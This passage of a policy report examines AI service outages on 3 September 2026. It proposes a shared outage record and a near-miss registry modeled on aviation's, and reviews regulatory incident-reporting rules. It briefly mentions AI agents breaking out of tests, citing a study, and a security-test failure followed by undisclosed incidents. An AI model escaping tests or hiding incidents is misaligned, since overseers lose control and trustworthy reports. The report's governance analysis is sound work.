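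A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the 31 incidents had the same mix of causes as the full set, random labels in those proportions would match about 43% of the time. The team's kappa of 0.89 would then mean about 29 of the 31 labels matched. With so few incidents, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 1.

This is good agreement, but it shows only that engineers who work together can apply their own rules consistently. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, also studied incidents at Microsoft and reached a kappa of 0.93 with a different list of five classes: infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), incorrect use by customers (14.1%) and operating errors (12.7%). They kept the best of several rounds of labeling, so 0.93 probably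 slightly overstates their agreement.

The two lists would often put the same fault in different classes. These examples are judgments based on the published definitions:

| Fault | Ranganathan and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A worn-out chip | Infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| A wrong setting in a deployment template | Infrastructure | Configuration |
| A crash caused by a programming mistake | Inference engine | Code bug |
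| A customer's faulty queries exhaust a machine | Inference engine | Incorrect use |

If one provider used the first list and another used the second, a reader might conclude that their services failed for different reasons when only the labels differed.

Part of the problem is that timeouts and crashes are symptoms. Chen and colleagues use separate lists for symptoms, causes and fixes, and they found that one symptom could have several causes. A shared format should also separate the three, and it should allow more than one cause. When an incident fitted several classes, Ranganathan and colleagues chose the one mentioned earliest in the incident summary, so the label could depend on how someone had written the summary. Under that rule, a report on an outage with two causes, such as OpenAI's on 23 July, would record only one of them.

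The Microsoft lists also need additions before they can describe the largest failures. About 96% of the 156 incidents affected only one endpoint (an address where customers reach a model), and the rules for infrastructure do not mention power or cooling. Engineers from several AI providers should independently label the same 50 or so post-mortems before a shared list is adopted. If Anthropic's and Google's engineers disagree about a class, the group should rewrite the definition or split the class.

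### A minimal AI outage record

An outage record has to be short enough for a tired engineer to complete. The one below has 12 fields, with deadlines staggered as in FIRE so that the company reports more as it learns more. Software would add an identifier, a version number and a sharing label. The entries use what Anthropic and SpaceXAI published about the events of 3 September, with times in UTC.

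| Field | When due | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | First message | Anthropic | SpaceXAI |
| Services affected | First message | Several models; only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 by 15:25 | Web, mobile apps, X, and the eastern and western US API |
| Start of impact | First message | 13:23 | 13:30 |
| Symptom | First message | Errors on some requests | Service unavailable |
| Share of requests failing | Hourly update | **Blank** | **Blank** |
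| Layer that failed | Hourly update | **Blank**; "infrastructure" could mean several | Data center |
| Site | Hourly update | **Blank** | Memphis; building **blank** |
| Supplier involved | Hourly update | **Blank** | None named; SpaceXAI called the site its own |
| End of impact | On recovery | 16:16 | 17:05 |
| Failed part, and when it failed | Final report | **Blank** | **Blank** |
| Cause, and confidence in it | Final report | **Blank** | **Blank** |
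| What restored service | Final report | **Blank** | **Blank**; only "corrective action" |

The completed fields show that the outages began seven minutes apart and overlapped for 2 hours 46 minutes. A program could flag them as possibly related but could not confirm that they were.

The most important blank is Claude's site. If Anthropic listed a data center outside Memphis that does not depend on SpaceXAI, a shared cause would become very unlikely. If it listed Colossus 1, SpaceXAI would still need to say which building had failed. A match would make a shared cause much more likely but would not prove it, because two unrelated failures can happen in one building on the same morning.

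Knowing which part failed and when could settle whether the outages had a common cause. If both companies traced their errors to the same power feed, and it failed shortly before 13:23, they would have found that cause. Knowing what restored service would also help. Claude recovered 49 minutes before Grok, which could mean that the faults were separate or that Anthropic had moved its work to other machines. The missing error rates matter for judging the outages' severity, but they would help little in determining whether the cause was shared.

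The record should also distinguish between "not yet known", "withheld" and "not applicable". Anthropic had identified the cause of its errors by 13:41, so an honest entry after that would have been "withheld". A coordinator would then have known that someone had the answer and could have asked for it in confidence.

Sites need standard codes, because software could not otherwise determine whether "Memphis compute center" and "Colossus 1" were the same place. FIRE identifies companies by their Legal Entity Identifier, an international code, and an AI group would need a similar register of data centers. Companies that don't want to reveal their sites could send the codes only to the coordinator, which would tell them when two records matched. Scrambling the codes would not hide them, since a member could scramble every code in the register and look for a match.

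Providers could add these fields to the machine-readable feeds that many status pages already have, and use a restricted TAXII collection for anything confidential. Smaller members should be able to fill in a web form that creates the record, to avoid the conversion problem that kept some organizations from contributing to AIS. The group should track how many members contribute and how often recipients act on a record, because a count of records alone could hide dependence on a single contributor.

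## Keeping a joint record of outages and near misses

A common format makes outage reports comparable, but somebody still has to collect them and look for patterns. This matters most for near misses, because a company that narrowly avoids an outage has nothing to post on its status page. US aviation has run a confidential registry of near misses for 50 years, and data-center operators have tried the same on a much smaller scale. The best-known records of AI incidents consist mostly of press reports of harm.

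### How aviation's registry works

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

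The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program the next year. The FAA expected people to report more if someone other than the regulator received the reports, so it pays for the program and NASA runs it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Anyone can report an unsafe event or a hazard, including pilots, controllers, flight attendants and mechanics. NASA does not let its analysts work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

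People who report also get limited immunity. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and the FAA learns of it from radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
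- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The FAA has also promised not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement. The promise doesn't cover reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached.

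NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles the remaining reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and group it with any others about the same event. They may phone the reporter for details. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, without keeping a copy. The strip serves as the reporter's proof of filing. The analysts delete other identifying details from the report and destroy the original. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the searchable database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA knows of no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management.

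When a report to NASA reveals a hazard, analysts alert the organization that can fix it, but they cannot order it to act. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, so the staff of a similar registry would probably spend most of their time on reports that lead to no warning. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The evidence for it therefore consists of fixes like the one in Los Angeles and safety rules that drew on its reports.

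### Why a count of reports is not a rate

ASRS now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The number of reports does not measure how dangerous flying is. It fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the industry. The FAA warns that most reports are unverified and that some groups are more likely to report than others. It advises against using the reports to find trends but considers them very effective for spotting hazards.

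Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, explain that a count of AI incidents mixes three things:

reports = failures per unit of use × amount of use × share of failures reported

A registry can receive more reports about an AI service even as the service becomes more reliable. Suppose a service has two failures per billion requests, handles 10 billion requests a year and reports half its failures. The registry would receive 10 reports a year. If the failure rate then halved while use tripled and the share of failures reported rose to 80%, the registry would receive 24.

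Abraham and colleagues compared press-based records of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The state also records the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The press-based records had only 75 incidents in more than ten years, recorded an average of 170 days late. Statistical corrections were not enough to recover the true risk from them. Abraham and colleagues therefore suggest borrowing a method from public health, in which experts use imperfect counts to judge whether a problem is rare, spreading or under control.

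Incident rates are easier to calculate when a known group of firms must report. EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, which the law firm Ropes & Gray puts at 0.18 per firm. Voluntary reports can also misrepresent the mix of causes. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency team, found a much higher rate of malicious activity in voluntary reports than in mandatory ones. A voluntary AI registry might likewise overrepresent attacks relative to routing errors.

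NASA once tried to measure aviation event rates by surveying pilots. The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) found that the survey had combined very different kinds of flying and defined some events vaguely. Asking AI providers "How many outages did you have?" for a shared registry would create the same problem, because companies disagree about what counts as an outage.

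### What data-center operators share

The Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers, keeps a database of Abnormal Incident Reports (AIRs). The institute's members share details of incidents, most of them near misses, under a nondisclosure agreement. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) rate the accuracy of AIRs as "good/very good" and that of public reports as "poor" in *Annual outage analysis 2026*. They work for the institute, but their ranking is plausible because members describe their own equipment and have no public audience to impress.

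The database holds more than 2,000 records, according to *Why ‘Incident Reporting’ is crucial to the data centre industry*, a blog post by the data-center operator Kao Data. ASRS receives about that many in a week. A small collection can still be useful when members own the same machines. Uptime Institute's *Making Use of Abnormal Incident Reporting (AIRs) Data (1994-2018)* describes a meeting where one member explained how AIRs had helped with a generator that kept failing. Consultants had blamed a bearing, and the manufacturer had been slow to provide data. Another member then recognized the same fault.

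The AIRs database would cover only part of an AI outage because it concerns sites and their equipment. It could help explain a cooling failure in Memphis but not a software fault in model serving. Even at the sites, the causes of failures in large AI training facilities are not yet well understood, according to Donnellan and colleagues.

The Data Center Incident Reporting Network (DCIRN) aimed to share lessons from failures more widely. Its founder, Ed Ansett, had seen the same failures recur at different companies, and DCD, a trade publication, blamed nondisclosure agreements for hiding the causes. According to The Energyst, the network began in 2017 and was modeled on CHIRP, a British confidential reporting program for aviation. DCIRN's secretariat removes names from each report before a technical committee sees it.

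TechTarget's *Initiative aims to improve data center incident reporting* gives an example of what such a network could prevent. Don Carless, a former member of the initiative's technical committee, reported a fault to a manufacturer and received a software patch. The manufacturer already had the patch but had sent it only to customers whose equipment had failed.

DCIRN became a nonprofit in 2020. Mission Critical later described the comparisons DCIRN would offer once its platform was "fully populated", but it is unclear whether that ever happened. Unlike ASRS, DCIRN had no steady government funding and could not offer immunity, which may explain why it remained small.

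### What the AI databases record

The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition of an incident. It accepts any "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and by September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697. None of the five entries on its front page that month was an outage. One concerned a medical transcription tool that had wrongly added drug use to a patient's record, and another concerned police officers who had used license-plate readers to track partners.

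The OECD's monitor finds incidents mainly through an automated search of the news. It added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD's definition requires actual harm but counts disruption of critical infrastructure as harm, so a large outage can qualify. The monitor recorded the events of 3 September.

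MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, runs a confidential scheme in which anyone can submit an incident and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymized data. MITRE lists Intel, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft among the companies involved. Each record is built on STIX and covers the affected system, its users, the attacker and how the incident was detected (MITRE, 2024). The attacker details would not apply to an accidental failure, such as a broken cooling pump. The wider project still concentrated on threats in 2026, when it reported work on simulating attacks against chatbots (MITRE, 2026).

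General software incident databases are closer to the subject. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) held nearly 10,000 public incident reports from almost 600 companies by 2022, according to Verica. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports* (Chu, Ilager and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,087 reports from AWS, Azure and Google Cloud and tests whether language models can turn them into tables. The models extracted basic facts with 75% to 95% accuracy, though even the best one got the end time wrong in about 11% of the AWS reports tested. Software can fill a registry with public reports cheaply, but it can't supply causes that companies left out, and the team could extract root causes only for Azure.

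| Record | Where entries come from | How far it covers outages |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Press reports and public submissions | Only if someone alleges harm or near harm |
| OECD monitor | Mostly automated news searches | Large outages that make the news |
| MITRE's scheme | Confidential submissions | Mainly those caused by attacks |
| VOID | Companies' public incident reports | Well, but only what companies publish |
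| AIRs | Members, under nondisclosure | Data-center failures and near misses |
| DCIRN | Anonymous submissions | Data-center failures and near misses |

None of these records systematically collects near misses in model serving. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

After OpenAI's security-test failure in summer 2026, AI developers found undisclosed incidents. Matias and Zhang do not say that news of the failure prompted the search, but the timing makes it likely. This suggests what developers miss without a registry, though it is only one case, and an unusually alarming one. A routine near miss would not have made headlines, so other companies would have heard of it only through a registry.

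An AI registry could copy much of ASRS, but it would need a different incentive. The FAA can waive a pilot's penalty, whereas an AI provider mostly fears losing customers or being sued, and US law offers little protection for reports of ordinary outages. The registry could at least make reporting easy by accepting copies of providers' internal incident records, as NASA does with reports from airlines' internal systems. It should also accept reports from individual engineers and customers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's generative AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

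There are so few providers that readers may be able to identify a company even if its name is removed. The registry could describe the hazard and leave out details of the event, such as the date and product. For example, reading that "an automated process reinstalled a setting that engineers had withdrawn" is enough for another company to check its own systems.

### Did the outages overlap by chance?

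A registry could also show whether AI services fail together more often than chance would explain. On 4 September 2026, Notebookcheck found 90-day uptimes of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai. ChatGPT was therefore down 0.36% of the time and Claude 0.6%. If their failures were independent and spread evenly, the expected overlap would be:

0.0036 × 0.006 × 8,760 hours = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes a year

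On 3 September the outages overlapped for about 34 minutes, counting only the time until OpenAI fixed its routing error. That is three years' worth of overlap in one morning, but it does not prove a common cause.

Eleven minutes is an average, and overlaps would be rare but longer. If every outage lasted an hour, ChatGPT would have about 32 a year and Claude about 53. By chance, their outages would overlap about once every two and a half years, for half an hour on average. An overlap of 34 minutes or more would happen about once in six years.

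ChatGPT and Claude are also only one pair. With Grok and Gemini included, there are six, and if every pair behaved like this one, an overlap that long would happen in one of them about once a year. People would notice whichever pair it was and ask what the two had in common.

The calculation also assumes that failures are equally likely at any hour. Engineers make most changes during working hours, when traffic is also heavier. Atlassian notes that many teams stop changing their software in late December, hoping to keep their services stable over the holidays. The September outages began at 9:23 a.m. New York time on a Thursday.

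Partial outages are another problem because they can be counted in different ways. Claude's failure on 3 September affected only some requests, but the 34-minute figure counts it as a full outage. If Anthropic's page uses Statuspage's formula, its uptime figure counts each minute of partial outage as 30% of a minute of downtime. In the extreme case where all of Claude's recorded downtime was partial, the recorded 0.6% would mean that something was wrong 2% of the time.

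| Assumption | Expected overlap a year |
|---|---|
| Failures spread evenly through the week | 11 min |
| Two thirds of failures in 50 working hours a week | 19 min |
| All failures in those 50 hours | 38 min |
| Failures spread evenly, but all of Claude's were partial | 38 min |
| All failures in working hours, and all of Claude's partial | 127 min |

Users switching from Claude to ChatGPT could also make outages overlap, so the overlap alone could not show whether a common supplier was at fault.

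Grok's failure makes it much less likely that the outages coincided by chance. If Grok was also down 0.6% of the time, all three services would be down together for about four seconds a year. With one-hour outages, all three would overlap about once in 300 years, or once in 26 years if every failure happened during working hours. Some link between the three is therefore probable, but a fault in Memphis could have caused both the Claude and Grok outages, and ChatGPT's could still have been a coincidence.

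### The data that would settle it

To measure whether services fail together, a registry would need several years of outages from every major provider, including short ones that never made the news. Each entry would need only the times and error rates from a standard outage record, but the registry would also need a rule for when one outage ends and another begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. For example, OpenAI's second period of errors on 3 September could count as part of the first outage or as a new one.

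Including more services would give an answer sooner. Ten services make 45 pairs, and if they all failed as often as ChatGPT and Claude, outages within those pairs would overlap by chance about 17 times a year. The registry could adjust that figure for working hours and compare it with the number of overlaps it recorded. Pooled records can also make a shared failure obvious. When an AWS storage service failed on 28 February 2017, Atlassian saw a jump in open incidents across its customers' status pages.

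To explain what happened on a single morning, the registry would need companies to report more than the site and the part that failed. A log of recent changes would show whether OpenAI had altered its routing just before 7:43. Minute-by-minute traffic figures would show whether requests to ChatGPT rose before the error or only after it. Providers could report these figures to a neutral collector as a percentage of normal traffic, which would show a surge without revealing how large each provider is.

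The registry should also record which services kept working. If SpaceXAI's other tenants in the same building had no trouble that morning, a building-wide failure would be unlikely. If Google's engineers saw a surge at 7:45 and narrowly contained it, their near miss would be some of the best evidence that the trouble spread as users switched from one service to the next.

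## Reporting to authorities and getting warnings back

A voluntary registry receives only what companies choose to send. Governments can require reports, but they have written most of their rules for banks, cyberattacks or AI that causes catastrophic harm. An ordinary AI outage fits none of these categories well. Few of the rules specify what reporting companies should get in return.

### Who must report, and how quickly

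| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline for the first report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms to their national authority | Major technology incidents, accidental or hostile | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | In force since January 2025 |
| UK incident rules | Financial firms to their regulators | Disruption to customers or their data that passes a risk threshold | As soon as practicable; for banks and insurers, normally within 24 hours of deciding that it qualifies | In force from 18 March 2027 |
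| UK critical third party rules | Nine designated suppliers to regulators and affected firms | Disruption to services the financial system depends on | As soon as practicable | In force; first suppliers covered since July 2026 |
| US bank rule, for banks | Banks to their federal regulator | Incidents that materially disrupt banking | 36 hours after deciding that it qualifies | In force since 2022 |
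| US bank rule, for suppliers | Service providers to their bank customers | Disruption lasting, or likely to last, four hours or more | As soon as possible | In force since 2022 |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Companies in 16 critical sectors to the agency CISA | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Final rule unfinished |
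| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers to the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Frontier AI developers to the state | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | In force from early 2027 |

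The *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and markets, gives the DORA deadlines. A firm has 72 hours after its first notice to send a fuller report, and then a month to send a final one with the root cause.

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/26* (2026) sets the UK deadline for banks and insurers. A firm must also update its report whenever the situation changes significantly, and complete it within 30 working days of the incident's end, or 60 if it can't manage that. Payment firms must make their first report within four hours of detecting an incident, according to *FCA and PRA publish final rules on operational incident reporting*, a summary by the law firm TLT.

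The White House received the final CIRCIA rule for review on 1 October and still had it on 10 November, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Such a review can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until 30 December. Until the rule takes effect, only civilian federal agencies must report incidents to CISA.

### Applying the rules to 3 September

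No rule in the table clearly required Anthropic, SpaceXAI or OpenAI to report its outage. A bank that relied on one of them might have had to. These answers are judgments, since no authority has published a ruling on the outages:

| Rule | Did the AI provider have to report? | Did a bank that relied on it? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | No, because it isn't a financial firm | Yes, if a critical function was down for more than two hours and the incident passed a second threshold |
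| UK incident rules, had they been in force | No | Only if it passed a regulator's threshold, such as a risk to the bank's soundness, a risk to financial stability, or a risk of intolerable harm to consumers |
| UK critical third party rules | No, because it isn't a designated supplier | No |
| US bank rule | Probably not, because no outage lasted four hours | Only if its banking services were materially disrupted |
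| CIRCIA, had the rule been final | Probably not, without signs of an attack | Probably not, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No |
| State AI laws | No | No |

Under DORA, the length of the outage could decide whether it counts as "major". An accidental failure is major if it affects critical services and passes two of several thresholds, such as service downtime of more than two hours and harm to more than 10% of the clients who use the service. Claude and Grok were both down for more than two hours. OpenAI fixed its routing error well within that time but closed the incident after 2 hours 12 minutes. A bank that used ChatGPT to check payments would therefore have needed its own logs to know whether its downtime had passed two hours.

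In the Prudential Regulation Authority's example of a reportable incident, which closely resembles a failure in Memphis, a cloud supplier's data center fails, a bank's payment platform goes offline, and the bank can't switch to another supplier. But the rules exclude near misses. If a bank had moved from Claude to another model without its customers noticing, it would not have had to report the switch, and the regulator would not have learned that the backup worked.

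The UK's rules for critical third parties come closest to what customers needed that morning. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Incident Reporting* rules, a designated supplier must describe the disruption to affected firms as well as to regulators. Wraight (2026) lists the nine designated suppliers in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. They include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceXAI. Wraight adds that oversight applies only to specific services, so Google's designation doesn't establish that it would have had to report trouble with Gemini.

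Indirect customers could also miss out on warnings. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2024) counts a firm as "affected" if the supplier sells it the disrupted service, or if the failure may seriously harm its assets, which include data and reputation. Suppose Claude fails because of a fault at AWS. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic isn't AWS's customer for that service, and AWS may not know that the bank exists. The bank would count as affected only if the failure may seriously harm its assets.

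The Grok outage was 25 minutes short of the four-hour threshold in the US bank rule. The rule also covers disruption reasonably likely to last that long, so a provider that expected a longer repair might have had to warn its bank customers during the outage. However, this duty applies only to certain services for banks, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose AI model is one of them.

The AI laws concern a different kind of danger. For infrastructure failures, the EU act's definition of a serious incident requires "serious and irreversible" disruption, but all three services came back the same day. The state laws focus on matters such as stolen models, loss of control and catastrophic harm. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test has clearly met the states' definition, and a broken cooling system or routing table is even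 further from meeting it.

One possible exception is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which requires cloud and data-center companies to report significant incidents, including accidents, and to send a first warning within 24 hours. It is debatable whether an AI provider counts as a cloud company under the directive.

The companies that knew the causes had no clear duty to report them, and the banks that might have had a duty didn't know the causes. A bank could have told its regulator that Claude failed at 6:23 a.m., but not whether the machines were in Memphis. Under the UK rules, a bank should take "reasonable steps" to get the root cause from its supplier, but it can't report the cause if the supplier refuses to disclose it.

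This matters more as finance relies more on AI from outside suppliers. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The UK Treasury could narrow the gap by designating an AI provider as a critical third party. The law doesn't limit how many third parties it can designate, but the government expects the number to stay small. Hospitals and software companies would still need their own rule.

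### What the first DORA reports contain

The European Supervisory Authorities' first annual figures show why a reporting law should cover accidents. Of the 3,383 major incidents in 2025, firms classed only 10% as cybersecurity incidents. They reported system failures in 51%, external events in 27% and payment problems in 18%. Firms could choose more than one type for each incident. A law limited to attacks would have missed about nine in ten of these incidents.

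Failures at suppliers and other third parties caused 29% of the incidents, or roughly 980. About a third of all incidents affected more than one country, and 8% affected more than ten. The published categories don't separate AI providers from other suppliers, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how often an incident at a bank started with an AI model.

The number of reports is also larger than the number of failures. Each affected firm files its own report, and small banks often share the same systems, so one fault can produce dozens of reports. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in the system that euro-area banks use for large payments. Payments stopped for about ten hours and securities settlement for about eight. Nobody had seen this fault before in similar systems anywhere, but it helped produce a visible jump in that month's reports.

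The total is too low, partly because the authorities left out incidents for which no final report had arrived by February 2026. These made up about 15% of the incidents firms had notified, which suggests that there were about 4,000 in all.

The figures on harm are less reliable than those on causes. Almost 60% of incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, but the authorities had to discard some of the client data. Nearly 40% of reports listed zero costs, and another 15% left the field blank. The authorities suspect mistakes, since firms are supposed to count the time their staff spend on an incident. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. The authorities planned to introduce automatic checks in 2026, like those already in the Financial Stability Board's format.

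### How an authority turns reports into a warning

A DORA report sent at the deadline would have arrived too late to help anyone during the Claude outage on 3 September. Claude began to fail at 15:23 Frankfurt time and had recovered by 18:16. If a bank there had lost a critical function at once and classed the incident as major after two hours, at 17:23, it would have had until 21:23 to send its first notice. The deadlines suit failures that last a day or are likely to happen again.

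In a longer outage, for example, a dozen banks in five countries might tell their national authorities that their Claude-based services have failed. Each authority would send the details to the European Supervisory Authorities and the European Central Bank, which can alert authorities in other countries. Analysts at these European bodies would notice that the reports share a supplier and a start time. Somebody would then call Anthropic to ask what has failed and how long the repair will take, and would call SpaceXAI if Grok is down too.

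The authority should send banks warnings they can act on. For example, "Claude and Grok are both down, so don't use one as the backup for the other" would be worth sending before anyone had proved a common cause, while "Several firms report problems with AI services" is too vague to help. The authority can leave out the names of the banks that reported, and it should say which facts it has confirmed.

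In July 2024, the EU's three supervisors announced the systemic cyber incident coordination framework for incidents that threaten financial stability. A three-hour AI outage would probably not activate it. The framework has a secretariat, a forum that develops and tests procedures, and a crisis group through which authorities coordinate their response. It connects authorities with one another, so a bank would still depend on its own supervisor to pass on what they learned.

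In the UK, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA coordinate through the Authorities' Response Framework. Firms and authorities meet in the Cross Market Business Continuity Group to agree on a collective response, and the Financial Sector Cyber Collaboration Centre analyzes threats and shares its findings with the industry. An AI provider that doesn't belong to these groups would need a contact in them before an outage, because the banks could describe only the symptoms.

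The failure at the security company CrowdStrike on 19 July 2024 shows how quickly a warning can go out when the supplier explains what went wrong. At 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, and many needed repair by hand.

The agency CISA published an alert the same day. It said the problem affected Windows but not Mac or Linux machines, was caused by an update, not an attack, and had a fix available. It also warned that criminals were already using the confusion to send fraudulent messages. Almost all of this depended on CrowdStrike identifying and disclosing the cause. After the September outages, an authority could have published an equally clear alert only if Anthropic and SpaceXAI had told it what failed.

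### The outages of 11–17 November 2026

Two months later, a series of outages hit organizations with much less in common. Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures within a week, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026). Microsoft said its own outage was not caused by AI.

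The public needs to know whether "no evidence of a link" means that investigators compared the organizations' suppliers and recent updates and found no match, or that nobody has made the comparison.

It also needs to know how unusual such a week is. If failures of this size happened at random, twice a week on average, there would be five or more in about 5% of weeks, or two to three weeks a year. Twice a week is a guess, which a joint record of outages could replace with a real figure.

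The organizations may have been under the same pressure to repair software quickly, even if they shared no equipment. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to urgent work on software flaws that AI had found. Many organizations were rushing out similar repairs, and hurried changes can break things. If several of the November failures began that way, a search for a shared data center would not find the cause, and the remedy would be to coordinate and test urgent updates.

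A useful public assessment would answer these questions:

- Which organizations gave investigators their logs, and which gave only a statement?
- Which suppliers, software versions and network routes did they share?
- What had each of them changed in the two days before its outage?
- Which failures were knock-on effects? Claude's trouble with its Microsoft 365 connector and with Apple sign-in fell in the same week, and counting these as separate failures could exaggerate the cluster.
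- What is still unknown, and when will the next update appear?

An authority could publish a one-page first version of a warning within a day, provided it states how confident the investigators are. Revising a preliminary finding is easier than dispelling rumors that have spread for a week.

### New channels for AI companies and governments

In July 2026 the White House announced a group that brings together AI developers and providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities found by advanced AI. The group could also help with outages if its members agreed to widen its purpose. It includes developers of open-source models and was created on an order President Trump gave in June, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

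The announcement does not mention outages, but the group connects the companies that run the models with the kinds of organizations that depend on them, such as banks, hospitals and energy networks. It also has a direct reason to care about failures like November's, because each flaw it shares leads somebody to install a fix, and a fix can cause an outage. Members should also tell one another when that happens. A hospital could then wait a few hours before installing the update, or test it on one machine first.

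An outage can also cause alarm between governments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" in talks with China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). The events of 3 September would probably not qualify. But in November 2025 Cloudflare's engineers mistook the effects of their own faulty file for an attack, and a government that lost an important AI service during a crisis could wrongly blame a rival in the same way.

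For a channel between two countries to work, they would have to agree on what triggers a message, who answers at any hour, and how much detail each must give. Because neither will want to reveal a weakness, a short message saying that a failure is accidental would be easier to agree on than a full explanation, but the other country would have little reason to believe it without some way to check.

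Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable domestic arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies' most concrete complaint is about duplicate reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026) cites a government review that found 52 federal incident reporting requirements in the US, in effect or proposed, not counting state data breach laws. CIRCIA allows a company to skip its report if it has already sent another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, but the proposed rule did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify.

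Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, replied that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). But Fein, Skeath and Leslie, lawyers who followed CISA's meetings with industry, expect that any harmonization could be limited (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026).

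The UK's approach is better. Under the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026), a firm will make one submission regardless of which financial regulators need it. Regulators also merged three planned reports into one and removed some of the fields, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26*. Nobody will know how well this works until firms begin using it in March 2027.

DORA offers another way to cut duplication, and it suits AI outages particularly well. Under certain conditions, a supplier can file one combined report for all the financial firms its failure affected. If 60 banks each had to send three reports about the same Claude outage, Anthropic could replace those 180 reports with three and fill in the cause, which the banks would have to leave blank. Banks could ask for this in their contracts without waiting for a new law.

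A second complaint is that reporting takes people away from the repair. Regulators have made allowances for this. The first DORA notice needs only limited information, and CISA would let companies add details later. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that a firm may need more than 24 hours if the incident requires all its resources, and it does not expect a senior manager to approve each report. But this means the regulator may hear about the worst failures last. A two-minute phone call from someone who isn't working on the repair would solve most of that problem.

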